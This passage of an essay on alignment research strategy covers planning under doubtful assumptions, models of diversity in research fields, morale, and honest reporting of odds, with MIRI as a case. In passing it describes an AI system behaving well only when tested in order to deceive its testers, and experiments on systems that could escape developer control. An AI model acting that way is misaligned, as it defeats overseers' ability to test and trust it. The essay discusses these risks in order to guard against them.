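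Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise, one at a time. Each studied a level for a while, decided that it looked basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. The assumptions were false and the plans failed. Each researcher then found a second assumption, which they thought likely only because the level seemed unsolvable without it, gave it about 70% too, and failed again. After a third round, all nine of their predictions had been wrong. One researcher lowered their estimate to 60% after a failure, which was the only sign of learning.

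If the 70% figure had been accurate and the predictions independent, the chance of nine failures would have been far below 1 in 10,000. Arnold suspects that people chose 70% because it was high enough to justify going ahead and low enough to leave them an excuse. Nobody had paid them to be confident or given them encouraging evidence. Their credence in the assumption rose because they couldn't have a plan without it.

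Some people in a later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic participants, did better. One produced a correct plan on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance of success. This person expected surprises but still didn't foresee the kinds of mistakes they made, and the experience left them doubting long-term planning altogether.

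These were informal sessions with a handful of people and no control group, so they can't show how common the mistake is, or whether pessimism or experience protected the later group from it. Arnold also notes that puzzles are more deliberately counterintuitive than research, though puzzles are also clearer and give definite feedback.

This reasoning had one advantage in the game that it would lack in alignment, because puzzle designers make sure their puzzles have solutions. If such a puzzle can be solved only if an assumption is true, the assumption must be true. The three researchers went wrong because they missed another solution. An alignment researcher can miss other solutions just as easily, and she has no guarantee that any solution exists. "It's impossible unless this is true" is therefore even weaker evidence for her than it was for them.

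Arnold doesn't conclude that people should stop working backward. When he practiced on puzzles, he often found the answer faster that way than by starting with whatever was easiest to move around. He has more hope for researchers who list their foundational assumptions and ask what they would do if those were wrong.

### Keeping a conditional plan honest

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure for dealing with doubtful assumptions in a plan, which the research organization RAND developed for the US Army. Planners start by listing the plan's assumptions and identifying those that are both important to its success and likely to fail.

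Assumptions are hard to name because people soon stop noticing the ones everyone shares. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on the same method, Dewar recalls telling a manufacturer's head of planning in late 2000 that the company seemed to be counting on the economic boom to continue. The man was taken aback, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Dewar recommends showing outsiders a list headed with the caveat that these are all the important assumptions the planners could think of, since a newcomer may add one that is too obvious for the planners to see.

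The careful company might write down that it assumes alignment is easy, and in particular that its training methods don't hide serious problems. It should then state its credence, although Dewar's method doesn't require it to. If its credence is 20%, it can honestly write, "We are planning for the 20% chance that this is true." If it writes only "we assume that this is true," a new employee may reasonably take that for a forecast.

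The company also has to count the harm if the assumption fails. If the chance that alignment is easy is 20%, the plan loses 1.2 points overall, so the company should drop or change it. Dewar distinguishes shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Repairing an unreliable car before a dinner date is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedge. Suppose the company hedges by keeping a strong team on methods for hard alignment. The hedge slows the company down, so the plan adds only 9 points if alignment is easy, but it loses only 2 if alignment is hard. The net effect is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 points, so the plan is barely worth doing.

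*We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends plans that still work if two of their three conditions fail. Google's safety plan has some of this breadth because it tries both to stop a model from pursuing the wrong goals and to limit the damage if it does. If three independent safeguards each have a 30% chance of working, there is a 2.7% chance that all three will work and a 66% chance that at least one will. A planner who can arrange for any one of them to be enough therefore has much less need to believe that her favorite will work.

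Finally, the company should say in advance what would end the plan. Dewar and colleagues call such a warning a signpost, an event or threshold that shows an assumption becoming more or less secure. They insist that it be unambiguous and that nobody could have produced it to mislead. The second requirement is hard to meet with AI, since a system that behaves well during a test may be doing so to deceive the testers. Good behavior alone is therefore a poor signpost, and the company would do better to compare how a system acts when it seems to know it is being tested with how it acts when it doesn't.

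With the hedge, the plan is no longer worthwhile if the company's credence in easy alignment falls below 2/11, or about 18%. Suppose a test would find a worrying difference 30% of the time if alignment is easy and 60% of the time if it is hard. After one such result, the credence should fall from 20% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.48), or about 11%, and the company should abandon the plan. If it hasn't written this down beforehand, its planners will probably find a reason to assume the test was wrong.

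## Does a research field need overconfident members?

A company that drops its plan after a worrying test may well be right. But if every group in a field drops the same idea after the same test, nobody will find out whether the test was misleading. Some philosophers of science have argued that a field therefore benefits from members who trust their ideas more than the evidence warrants. If they are right, overconfidence could harm a researcher's own judgement and still help humanity. That would be a better argument for overconfidence than the small effects on individual performance that psychologists have found.

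### Ten researchers and two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them. They never find the structure, because only the models would have revealed it.

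The chemists go wrong because each extra person on the same approach adds less than the one before. Suppose ten researchers can work on two approaches to alignment, at most one of which can succeed. If *n* people work on an approach, its chance of success is:

- First approach: 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)
- Second approach: 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

A researcher who ignores her colleagues has an 18% chance of success on the first approach and 9% on the second, so she chooses the first. If all ten researchers do this, the field has a 58% chance of success. Since the approaches can't both succeed, the field's chance under any other split is the chance that the first group succeeds plus the chance that the second does.

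| People on the first approach | People on the second approach | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 66.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 71.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 74.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 75.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 74.9% |
| 0 | 10 | 29.2% |

The tenth person on the first approach adds only 0.7 percentage points, while the first person on the second adds 9. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that only one approach can work. If the two could succeed independently, the 6–4 split would still give about 64%.

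Overconfidence could produce the best split if exactly four of the ten wrongly thought the second approach was better. But if all ten made that mistake, the field's chance of success would fall to 29%. Overconfident people help only when they happen to favor an approach that has too few people working on it.

A calibrated researcher who sees nine colleagues on the first approach can deliberately join the second while still thinking the first is more likely to work, because her move raises the field's chance of success by about 8 points. Kitcher objects that someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to work on an idea she thinks is probably false. She does have a reason if she cares about what the whole community achieves. Kitcher thinks scientists in general would need a lot of altruism to meet this ideal, but alignment researchers seem to need less, because they will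 survive if anyone solves the problem.

Selfish people can also spread out across approaches without misjudging the odds. Suppose all ten want a prize for solving the problem, and everyone on the winning approach is equally likely to get it. If all ten work on the first approach, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize, so someone will switch to the second for a 9% chance. Another person follows. A third would lower her own chance from 7.1% to 6.6% by switching, so the group settles with eight people on the first approach and two on the second, which gives a 72% chance of success.

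The prize works less well when an approach needs a team. Suppose, using another of Kitcher's formulas, that four people are enough to get the full benefit of an approach, but one person working alone on the second approach would have only a 4.7% chance of success. Nobody with a 6% chance at the prize would switch alone. Two people who switched together would have a 15% chance between them, or 7.5% each, so both would gain. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory can solve this by moving several people at once.

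### When everyone hears the same bad news

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, but in a computer model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010, scientists have to learn them. His motivating example was research on stomach ulcers. A 1954 study by a doctor named Palmer found no bacteria in the stomachs of over 1,000 patients, partly because he used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. According to Zollman, nearly all researchers worked on stomach acid instead because of this study. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, and received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

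The model treats research as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines once called one-armed bandits. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In Zollman's version, the two machines are two methods, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a random opinion of both methods, worth no more than a few earlier trials.
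2. She tries the method she thinks is better 1,000 times.
3. She shares her results with the colleagues she is connected to.
4. Everyone updates their estimates by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those they have received.
5. They repeat the process, for up to 10,000 rounds.

Chance alone typically moves the result of 1,000 trials by about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the real difference between the methods. So the better method can easily do badly at first. If everyone hears about those early results, they may all switch to the worse method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

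Zollman found that groups did better when their members communicated less. Scientists arranged in a ring, each hearing from only two neighbors, found the better method more often than scientists who all heard from one another. Unlucky results in one part of the ring spread slowly, so someone elsewhere was usually still using the better method.

Stubbornness had a similar effect. Suppose a scientist estimates a method's success rate at 50%, then sees it succeed in only 480 of 1,000 trials. Her estimate drops to 48.0% if her initial opinion counts as much as four earlier trials, but only to 49.8% if it counts as much as 10,000. When Zollman gave scientists strong enough initial opinions, the fully connected group became the most successful, because its members kept testing both methods and eventually had plenty of evidence to persuade them. But stubborn scientists in a ring often failed to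 agree within 10,000 rounds, because they needed a lot of evidence to change their minds and received very little.

Zollman concluded that a field needs *transient diversity*, meaning that its members should disagree long enough to test the options properly and then stop disagreeing.

The stubborn scientist starts with the same 50% estimate as her flexible colleague, so she is no more optimistic. She is overconfident because she treats a guess as if it rested on thousands of trials. A stubborn pessimist would test her preferred method just as persistently if she thought the alternative was worse. So even if a field needs stubborn scientists, it doesn't follow that they should raise their estimates of success.

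### Groups with confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) presents a version of this model in which each scientist always accepts her own data but may ignore a colleague's. The more the colleague's data surprise her, the less likely she is to accept them. If she had given a colleague's result a 10% chance, she accepts it 56% of the time with a mild bias and 17% of the time at the strongest setting.

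In simulations of 1,000 groups at each setting, groups with more bias agreed on the better method more often. Scientists who preferred that method were harder to discourage, so they went on producing evidence for it. But the more biased groups also took longer to agree. Every unbiased group reached a consensus within 10,000 rounds, whereas a few of the most biased groups still hadn't after 30,000.

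This benefit depends on everyone having at least some chance of accepting any result. When Gabriel and O'Connor made the scientists in their model reject sufficiently surprising data outright, some groups split permanently into camps that couldn't persuade each other. In a talk on a different model of bias, Zollman reported that biased communities can outperform unbiased ones, but that small changes in who talks to whom can turn an excellent community into an abysmal one. A research leader who encouraged bias in her field couldn't know which kind she was creating.

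Mild bias also helps in several other models, so the result isn't specific to one program. But it depends on the problem being hard. Gabriel and O'Connor chose a difference of only 0.1 percentage points between the methods because groups solve easier versions without much trouble. When almost every group would find the better method anyway, stubbornness mainly delays them.

Groups can also get the benefits of bias in other ways. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms help groups in the same way, including slowness to change habits, errors in communication and sparse networks. *Better than Best* models people who look at one another's solutions and copy one that improves on their own. Groups whose members chose at random among the better solutions could outperform groups whose members always copied the best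 one, without anyone overrating their own work.

Communication can also help. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity* models scientists who have different standards for a good approach, and finds that they do best when they communicate constantly. They should even share approaches they consider worthless, because a colleague with other standards may find one invaluable. This model seems closer to alignment research than Zollman's in one respect, since alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution as well as about which method will produce one.

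### What is rational for one person and for a group

The independence thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks prove some general results about when individuals succeed but their group doesn't, or the reverse. They count a way of learning as successful if the chance of choosing the best option approaches 100% as research continues.

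For the first claim, they describe a scientist who experiments less when she sees more results from other people. She experiments enough to find the best option when she works alone, but in a group of people like her, everyone may cut back on experiments too soon and settle on a worse option.

For the second, they describe scientists who each have a favorite option. In round *n*, a scientist tries her favorite with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise uses whatever has worked best so far. A scientist working alone can get stuck on a poor favorite that starts well, because she never deliberately tries anything else. But if every option is somebody's favorite, someone will keep testing the best one, and news of its success will eventually reach everyone. The favorites need little special treatment, since each scientist can expect to choose hers deliberately only seven or eight times in the first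 1,000 rounds.

One version of the thesis fails, because a group will succeed if each member learns in a way that would succeed in any network, however badly her colleagues behaved. So individual and group rationality needn't conflict when individuals learn this robustly.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues deliberately model scientists' actions and leave out their beliefs. A scientist could follow the rule about favorites while thinking her own favorite was probably inferior. The proof therefore supports having an advocate for every option, but it doesn't show that advocates must be overconfident.

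It is also hard to show that any real group succeeded *because* its members were irrational. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge scepticism about such explanations. A prominent example is the information cascade, in which people follow others' earlier choices instead of their own information. Rich and Liu reinterpret this as a form of cooperation. Similarly, working on the less likely approach may be sensible for a researcher whose nine colleagues are working on the more likely one, even though her choice looks irrational when considered alone.

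### Spreading out without believing more

A field can draw people to neglected approaches by changing their rewards. Scientists usually give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. According to *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that this priority rule encourages a beneficial diversity of methods. The rule works much like Kitcher's prize, since people who join a crowded approach compete with more people for the same credit.

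But if judges can't tell a real solution to alignment from one that only seems plausible, a prize for being first will reward people who announce early and argue well. The incentive that moved two people to the second approach could also tempt them to exaggerate their results.

A funder can produce the split more directly. She can agree with everyone that the first approach is likelier to work and still pay for six people on it and four on the second, because she considers what each additional person would contribute. She should probably also protect the four. In the 6–4 split, a researcher has an 8.8% chance of winning the prize on the first approach and 5.7% on the second, so choosing the second hurts her career even when it is better for the field. Longer grants could compensate for this. But a field with one dominant funder depends on that funder's judgement, so it helps to have several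 who compare notes and avoid all backing the same approach.

Money can get a researcher to work on an unlikely approach, but it may not get her to defend it after a bad year. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes an attitude that could. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies the bright colors of the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colors warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie agrees that this is more likely. But she takes up a newer theory, that the moths use the colors to signal to one another, because hardly anyone is working on it. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside her professional work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

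Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude *endorsement*. A researcher who endorses a theory uses it as a premise in her work, plans her research around it, takes on a duty to defend it and doesn't drop it at the first strong objection. She must also regard it as a live possibility and aim to promote healthy inquiry. Like acceptance, endorsement allows someone to rely on a claim she doubts, but it also involves advocating the claim publicly. It applies only within a field of research, so Ellie may bet against her own theory outside that setting.

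On this view, a shortage of people working on a theory can be a reason to endorse it, but not to believe it. Palmira, in *Rational Hypothesis*, also looks for an attitude that would let a person's view direct her research when the evidence doesn't support believing it. *The Mix Matters* draws a related distinction, in a bandit model of disagreement, between norms for belief and norms for inquiry.

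Some scientists already seem to work this way. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher cites Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist who has repeatedly defended the theory that humans domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that if he was being bold, he would give it 7 out of 10.

An advocate who asserts things she doesn't believe could mislead people. Fleisher reduces this danger by distinguishing two kinds of assertion. When Larson's colleagues hear him say that dogs were domesticated twice, they should take it as a contribution to a debate and challenge it. But if a biologist says that a DNA test gave a certain result, her colleagues will add the result to their evidence, so she has to meet the usual high standard. *A Defense of Endorsement* answers the charge of insincerity by arguing that endorsement isn't deceptive. This is convincing among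 specialists who know the convention, but less so when a company executive or a journalist hears the same sentence and takes it as a forecast.

Endorsement also has to last through years of practice. In the experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, expecting to persuade others was enough to make people overconfident. Someone like Ellie, who spends a decade arguing for her theory, may well come to believe it just because she has argued for it. A written record of her earlier credences would help her notice the change, as it would help anyone deep in a plan. If she can't keep defending a theory she doubts, some of a field's most persistent advocates may be overconfident anyway. That would be a drawback of having advocates, and it wouldn't give anyone a reason to cultivate the bias.

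### False successes and dangerous tests

These models leave out two of the main dangers in alignment research. Kitcher assumes that any answer is recognizably right or wrong. For theories, he makes what he calls the "very optimistic assumption" that nature isn't hostile, so a theory that overcomes all its problems is correct. In the bandit models, scientists get a clear count of successes and failures after every round. But an alignment method can pass every available test and still fail on a more capable system. A system that deceives its testers is also close to the hostile nature that Kitcher rules out.

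A 6–4 split can lose its advantage if the four people on the second approach wrongly convince a company that their method works, and the company relies on it even though the other six have found one that does. If this happens in 10% of the cases where the six succeed, the chance of a good outcome falls from 76% to 70%, which is still better than the 58% from putting everyone on the first approach. If it happens in 40% of those cases, the chance falls to 55%, which is worse. The split stops being worthwhile when the mistake happens in about a third of those cases. Overconfidence may help keep the four at work, but it also makes this mistake more likely. Four people who endorse their approach and judge its results soberly would give the field the same diversity at less risk.

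The value of stubbornness also depends on how much time a group has. Zollman's scientists can run millions of trials, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues define success by what happens if research goes on forever. Gabriel and O'Connor note that a group that needs a decent option soon may do better with less stubbornness, even if that makes it less likely to find the best one. Researchers who think they have only a few years are in roughly that position, though agreeing quickly on a method that doesn't work wouldn't help them.

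The models also assume that trying the worse option does little harm. In Zollman's simulation, it causes one extra failure in every 1,000 trials. Much alignment research, such as proving theorems or studying small models, is almost as safe, so many stubborn people can work on it without doing much harm. But some experiments might require a very capable system that could escape its developers' control. If ten groups each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging such an experiment safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one will go ahead. More diverse opinions make this worse, because the most confident group effectively decides. For experiments like these, a group should have to convince people outside it before it starts.

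## Should a strategy be chosen partly for its effect on morale?

The *morale effect* of a strategy is the change in people's effort that results from adopting or announcing it. A funder who pays six researchers to work on one approach and four to work on another is assuming that all ten will work equally hard, but often they won't. The morale effect can be large enough to reverse a choice between two plans.

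Suppose a research leader has to choose one plan for her whole organization. With everyone's full effort, plan A has a 6% chance of success and plan B has 5%. But plan A means years of bleak work, and she expects it to hold only half of her staff's effort, while plan B would hold 80%. If the chance of success is proportional to effort, her real options are:

- Plan A: 6% × 0.5 = 3%
- Plan B: 5% × 0.8 = 4%

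She should choose plan B, and this doesn't require anyone to believe anything false. She can tell her staff that plan A has better odds on paper. Her estimate of how hard they will work is a forecast, like the climbers' estimate of how a rest day would affect them.

The answer depends on how much effort matters. If success rises only with the square root of effort, plan A has a 4.2% chance of success and plan B has 4.5%, so B is slightly better. If half of the staff's effort is enough to get the full benefit of either plan, A is better. The leader should also find out whether she can make plan A less bleak. If success is proportional to effort, and shorter projects with visible results would raise effort on plan A from 50% to 70%, its chance of success would rise to 4.2%, higher than plan B's.

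### Can anyone trust an estimate of morale?

The best argument for ignoring morale is that leaders can easily skew their estimates of it. The 6% and 5% figures rest on arguments about the plans, which other people can examine. Nobody can check in advance that plan A will keep 50% of people's effort and plan B 80%, and fairly small changes to those numbers reverse the result. At 65% and 70%, plan A gives 3.9% and plan B gives 3.5%. A leader who prefers plan B because it is easier to raise money for may, without noticing, settle on figures that favor it.

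Even unbiased guesses about how people will respond are often poor, as the academics found when they tried to predict the effects of climate messages. Gioino (2026) describes another misjudgement in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Soares, now MIRI's president, advised the researcher Jacob Coxon to consider organizing his coworkers at Anthropic instead of quitting. Coxon quit shortly afterwards, in September 2026, and posted a warning about extinction. Soares's own warnings have since reached a wider audience, and he now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored him.

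Supporters of a bad plan can also defend it by saying that "people need hope." This is equally true whatever the plan's merits, and they can use it to accuse anyone who finds a flaw of damaging morale. But morale can raise a plan's chance only to what it would be at full effort. Plan A has a 3% chance even at half effort, so a rival needs more than a 3% chance at full effort to beat it. If a critic shows that plan B has only a 2% chance at full effort, plan A is better however enthusiastic people are about plan B. So the leader should first settle the odds at full effort, preferably with people who have no favorite, and then estimate how much effort each plan would get.

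A leader who ignores morale and compares only 6% with 5% is assuming that both plans will get the same share of people's effort. Here, that assumption would reduce humanity's chance of success by a quarter. A plan is worse if nobody will carry it out, just as it is if nobody can afford it. If the leader is unsure of her estimates, she can use ranges. If plan A would keep 40–60% of her staff's effort and plan B 70–90%, A gives a 2.4–3.6% chance and B gives 3.5–4.5%, so B is better in almost every case.

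People should be more suspicious of this reasoning when they apply it to themselves. "I'd only work half as hard on plan A" may be an accurate forecast, but it can also be an excuse, because the speaker has some control over whether it comes true. Someone like Bob, who works hard even on plans he expects to fail, has no morale-based reason to prefer plan B.

### Announcing a better number

The leader could also lie. If she announced that plan A had a 10% chance of success, her staff might give it 90% of their effort, and its real chance would rise to 6% × 0.9 = 5.4%. That is 1.4 percentage points more than plan B offers with honest figures. By Gowers's arithmetic, the difference is worth more than 110 million lives in expectation. The announcement would still be false, since even full effort gives plan A only a 6% chance, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences has to take a gain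 that large seriously.

The leader's calculation is incomplete, because people will use the 10% figure for more than deciding how hard to work. Suppose a government would pause AI development if it thought researchers had less than a 9% chance of success, and a pause would give humanity a 9% chance of survival. The government will pause if the leader is honest, but not if she has announced 10%, in which case humanity's chance of survival is 5.4%. The lie therefore raises the chance of survival by 1.4 percentage points if no such decision comes up and lowers it by 3.6 if one does, so it stops being worthwhile once the probability of such a decision reaches 28%.

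People in AI safety are making decisions like this now. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028. If the leading company doesn't solve alignment in time, Jurkovic thinks avoiding catastrophe may require pausing or greatly slowing development within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic therefore urges most nontechnical people in the field to switch to campaigning for a pause or slowdown. Someone who had heard an inflated estimate of the chance that alignment research will succeed would see less reason to switch.

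A false figure can also keep people on a failing plan. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in 2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. The leader's staff might similarly agree to switch to plan B if plan A's chance of success falls below 4%. If a disappointing experiment then halves the odds, the true chance falls from 5.4% to 2.8%, and they should switch. But staff who were told 10% will think the chance is still 5.3%, so they will carry on.

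Colleagues also can't correct the false figure. If the leader says 6% and explains why, someone who finds a mistake in her reasoning can show her that it should be 3% or 12%. But she didn't reach 10% by reasoning about the plan, so finding a mistake in her reasons won't change it. Colleagues who trust her may move their estimates towards 10%, and their agreement will then make it look better supported than it is.

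Finally, her staff may find out. If they then gave plan A only 20% of their effort, its chance of success would fall to 1.2%. If the probability of early discovery is *d*, lying gives plan A an expected chance of success of 5.4 − 4.2*d* percent, which beats plan B only if *d* is below one-third. The risk is probably higher than that for someone who has to defend a number for years to people whose work involves arguing about probabilities. Discovery would also make people doubt her true statements. If she later warned a company that its new system was dangerous, its managers would have a good excuse to ignore her.

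These harms don't always outweigh the benefit. Suppose a mountain guide's exhausted client will freeze unless he keeps walking. The hut is forty minutes away, and she tells him it is twenty. He has no other decision to make, nobody else will use the number, and he'll probably be indoors soon after he learns the truth. A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, should agree that the guide is right to lie. Anyone who objects needs a reason besides the results, such as the client's right to an honest answer. The consequentialist should say the same about the research leader if her staff would use the 10% only as encouragement, would almost certainly never discover the truth, and would work as hard as she expects.

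But she is badly placed to know that all this is true. In experiments by Tenney and her colleagues, people greatly overestimated how much optimism would improve performance. If the announcement raised effort on plan A to only 65% instead of 90%, she would have lied for a 3.9% chance of success, slightly less than she would have had with plan B without lying. So even a consequentialist can support a general rule against inflating the odds, on the grounds that leaders who decide case by case will lie more often than they should. This argument depends on leaders being poor judges of when to lie, and it doesn't show that every such lie does harm.

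### MIRI's reasons

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, released that January, explained why policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but policymakers and the public had responded to warnings about extinction better than the leaders had expected. They thought the new policy work was "very unlikely to save us," but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to succeed. They also warned against giving up and, as Yudkowsky had in 2022, against piling up optimistic assumptions.

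MIRI didn't mention staff morale among these reasons, but it did consider other people's motivation. An international halt to AI development would work very well if governments enforced it but hardly at all otherwise, and MIRI had come to think they were more willing to do so. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a commentator finds MIRI's account of the risk compelling but sees "almost zero chance" of humanity giving up such powerful AI. The commentator suggests, as a possible compromise, working hard on alignment while slowing development as much as possible. Both consider how much effort a plan will get, but they disagree about how much governments would put into a halt.

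MIRI could compare its options properly because it had been frank about its own research. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed." If he had inflated its prospects to keep the researchers motivated, MIRI would have had less reason to look for alternatives. The 2024 update included a dissent from Lisa Thiergart, a staff member who thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run. She expected more from technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies than from philosophical ones aimed at the public.

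In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, published in May, MIRI rejected advice to be more diplomatic. Its communications manager gave three reasons:

- Many other organizations already took the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered down the message in public.
- Audiences know when someone is manipulating them.
- Only the "full unvarnished message" would motivate governments to do enough. The manager thought this was probably the most important reason.

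The manager's main reason for candor is thus its effect on motivation, so if legislators turned out to do more after hearing a milder forecast, the same reason would favor the milder forecast. A MIRI writer who gives his name as Mitch described a firmer rule in December 2024, in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. He regards apathy as his great enemy, but he writes that MIRI's staff don't say things they don't believe, and that they want to sound as alarmed as the situation warrants "(and no more)."

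This rule also forbids exaggerating the danger, which may tempt campaigners more than exaggerating the chance of success. One of Mitch's readers thought the slogan "if we build it we all die" already overstated the field's certainty. The reader suggested telling the public that some experts put the risk at 99% and others at 1%, since even a 50% chance of everyone dying should be alarming enough. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the organization gives its own view and doesn't claim to represent a consensus. Both approaches can be honest. Someone who puts the risk at 95% can also report the range of expert opinion, as long as she doesn't present the middle of it as her own estimate.

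Candor doesn't make MIRI right. A critic of its communications strategy put the risk below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to believe it was 80% or more. The critic also complained that they rarely make predictions anyone could test before the catastrophe. Another reader worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Someone replied that people *should* trust MIRI's other views less if it turned out to be wrong about alignment, and a MIRI staff member agreed. People can learn whom to trust this way only if forecasters publish the figures they really believe.

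MIRI has kept to this policy since. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), Yudkowsky concedes that his message might turn some people off but insists that someone has to say what is happening. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) repeated the claim from his and Soares's book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. It denied exaggerating for effect, but added that the situation is "not hopeless," because nobody has built superintelligence yet. These statements are consistent, since a person can be nearly certain that building superintelligence this way would kill everyone and still think that people can prevent it from being built.

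MIRI chooses its subjects partly for their effect on readers. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its news service AI StopWatch covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that people who aren't worried about extinction will become more willing to hear about it. This attracts readers without changing the stated risk. A 2023 statement by hundreds of scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also appealed to a wide audience. It called for making the risk of extinction a global priority but gave no probability, so people with very different forecasts could sign it.

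Speakers can also make a grim forecast more useful by telling people what to do about it. After Coxon's resignation, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not done this. Soares does, by calling for an international ban on building superintelligence. In October 2026 he said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left, but that he doesn't think this is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it.

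Gioino reports that Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for about ten years. If he had described AI as much more dangerous than he believed it was in order to rouse the public, a listener who followed his example could reach old age with no savings.

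## Can one person work as an optimist and report as a realist?

A researcher who refuses to inflate her project's odds may still want to practice *working optimism*, which means acting, feeling and planning day to day as if the project will succeed, even if her credence is low. This is coherent if she can rely on a claim without believing it, though it can sound like self-deception.

### Believing and accepting

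The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true when thinking about it, and argued that a person can accept a claim as a premise for a task without that feeling. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, adds that people can choose what to accept but not what to believe. His example is the captain of a football defense who must guess the other team's next play. The captain thinks a run up the middle is most likely, so he lines up his players to stop one, though he doesn't feel sure it's coming.

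A person can also accept different claims for different tasks. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is just as relevant. He distinguishes acceptance from supposing the claim or pretending that it's true. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, collects standard examples. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that her client is innocent without believing it. Someone working out where a projectile will land may rely on Newton's laws, even though the evidence for relativity contradicts them.

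Belief doesn't have this freedom, because it aims at truth. *Doxastic Deliberation* points out that "aims" has to cover any process that tracks the truth, including perception, because people form many beliefs just by looking around, without pursuing a goal. The evidence about a project is the same in the laboratory as in the funder's office, so the researcher's credence should be the same in both places.

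Alston's version of acceptance doesn't quite fit a pessimist. The captain in his example accepts that the quarterback will make the most likely play, and Alston says the captain couldn't have accepted that the quarterback would run the wrong way. A researcher who thinks her project will probably fail may therefore only be adopting a working hypothesis, which Alston considers a weaker attitude than acceptance. On his account, someone who accepts a claim also tends to say it's true when asked. The researcher needs the narrower kind of acceptance that Cohen and Bratman describe, which she can confine to her work on the project.

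### A project at 15%

Suppose a researcher gives her project a 15% chance of success. She works as if it will succeed. She repeats the runs that fail, keeps her code tidy enough for others to use, and books computer time for the final experiment. When her funder asks about the odds, she says 15%. She also uses 15% when she decides whether to turn down another job.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the same squared penalty that applied to the jumper in Greaves's Leap. Lower scores are better. If 15% is the right figure, her expected score for reporting it is:

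0.15 × (1 − 0.15)² + 0.85 × (0 − 0.15)² = 0.1275

If she reports 50% instead, she scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Reported chance | Score if the project succeeds | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1375 |
| 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1375 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A researcher who believes her project has a 15% chance of success gets the best expected score by reporting 15%. Reporting 25% to encourage people or 5% to sound hard-headed would lower her expected score by the same amount. But if the project succeeds, her 15% will look worse than a colleague's 50%. The advantage of honest reporting shows up only over many forecasts, and only if somebody keeps the scores. A funder who gives the most money to whoever reports the highest figure gives people a financial reason to exaggerate.

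The researcher can sensibly report 15% confidence that her method works, even though it either works or doesn't, and even if mathematical facts she hasn't worked out already determine which. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses a similar case. Amy knows that her package arrived only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Her evidence settles the question, but she hasn't done the calculation, so she can reasonably be 50% confident that it arrived.

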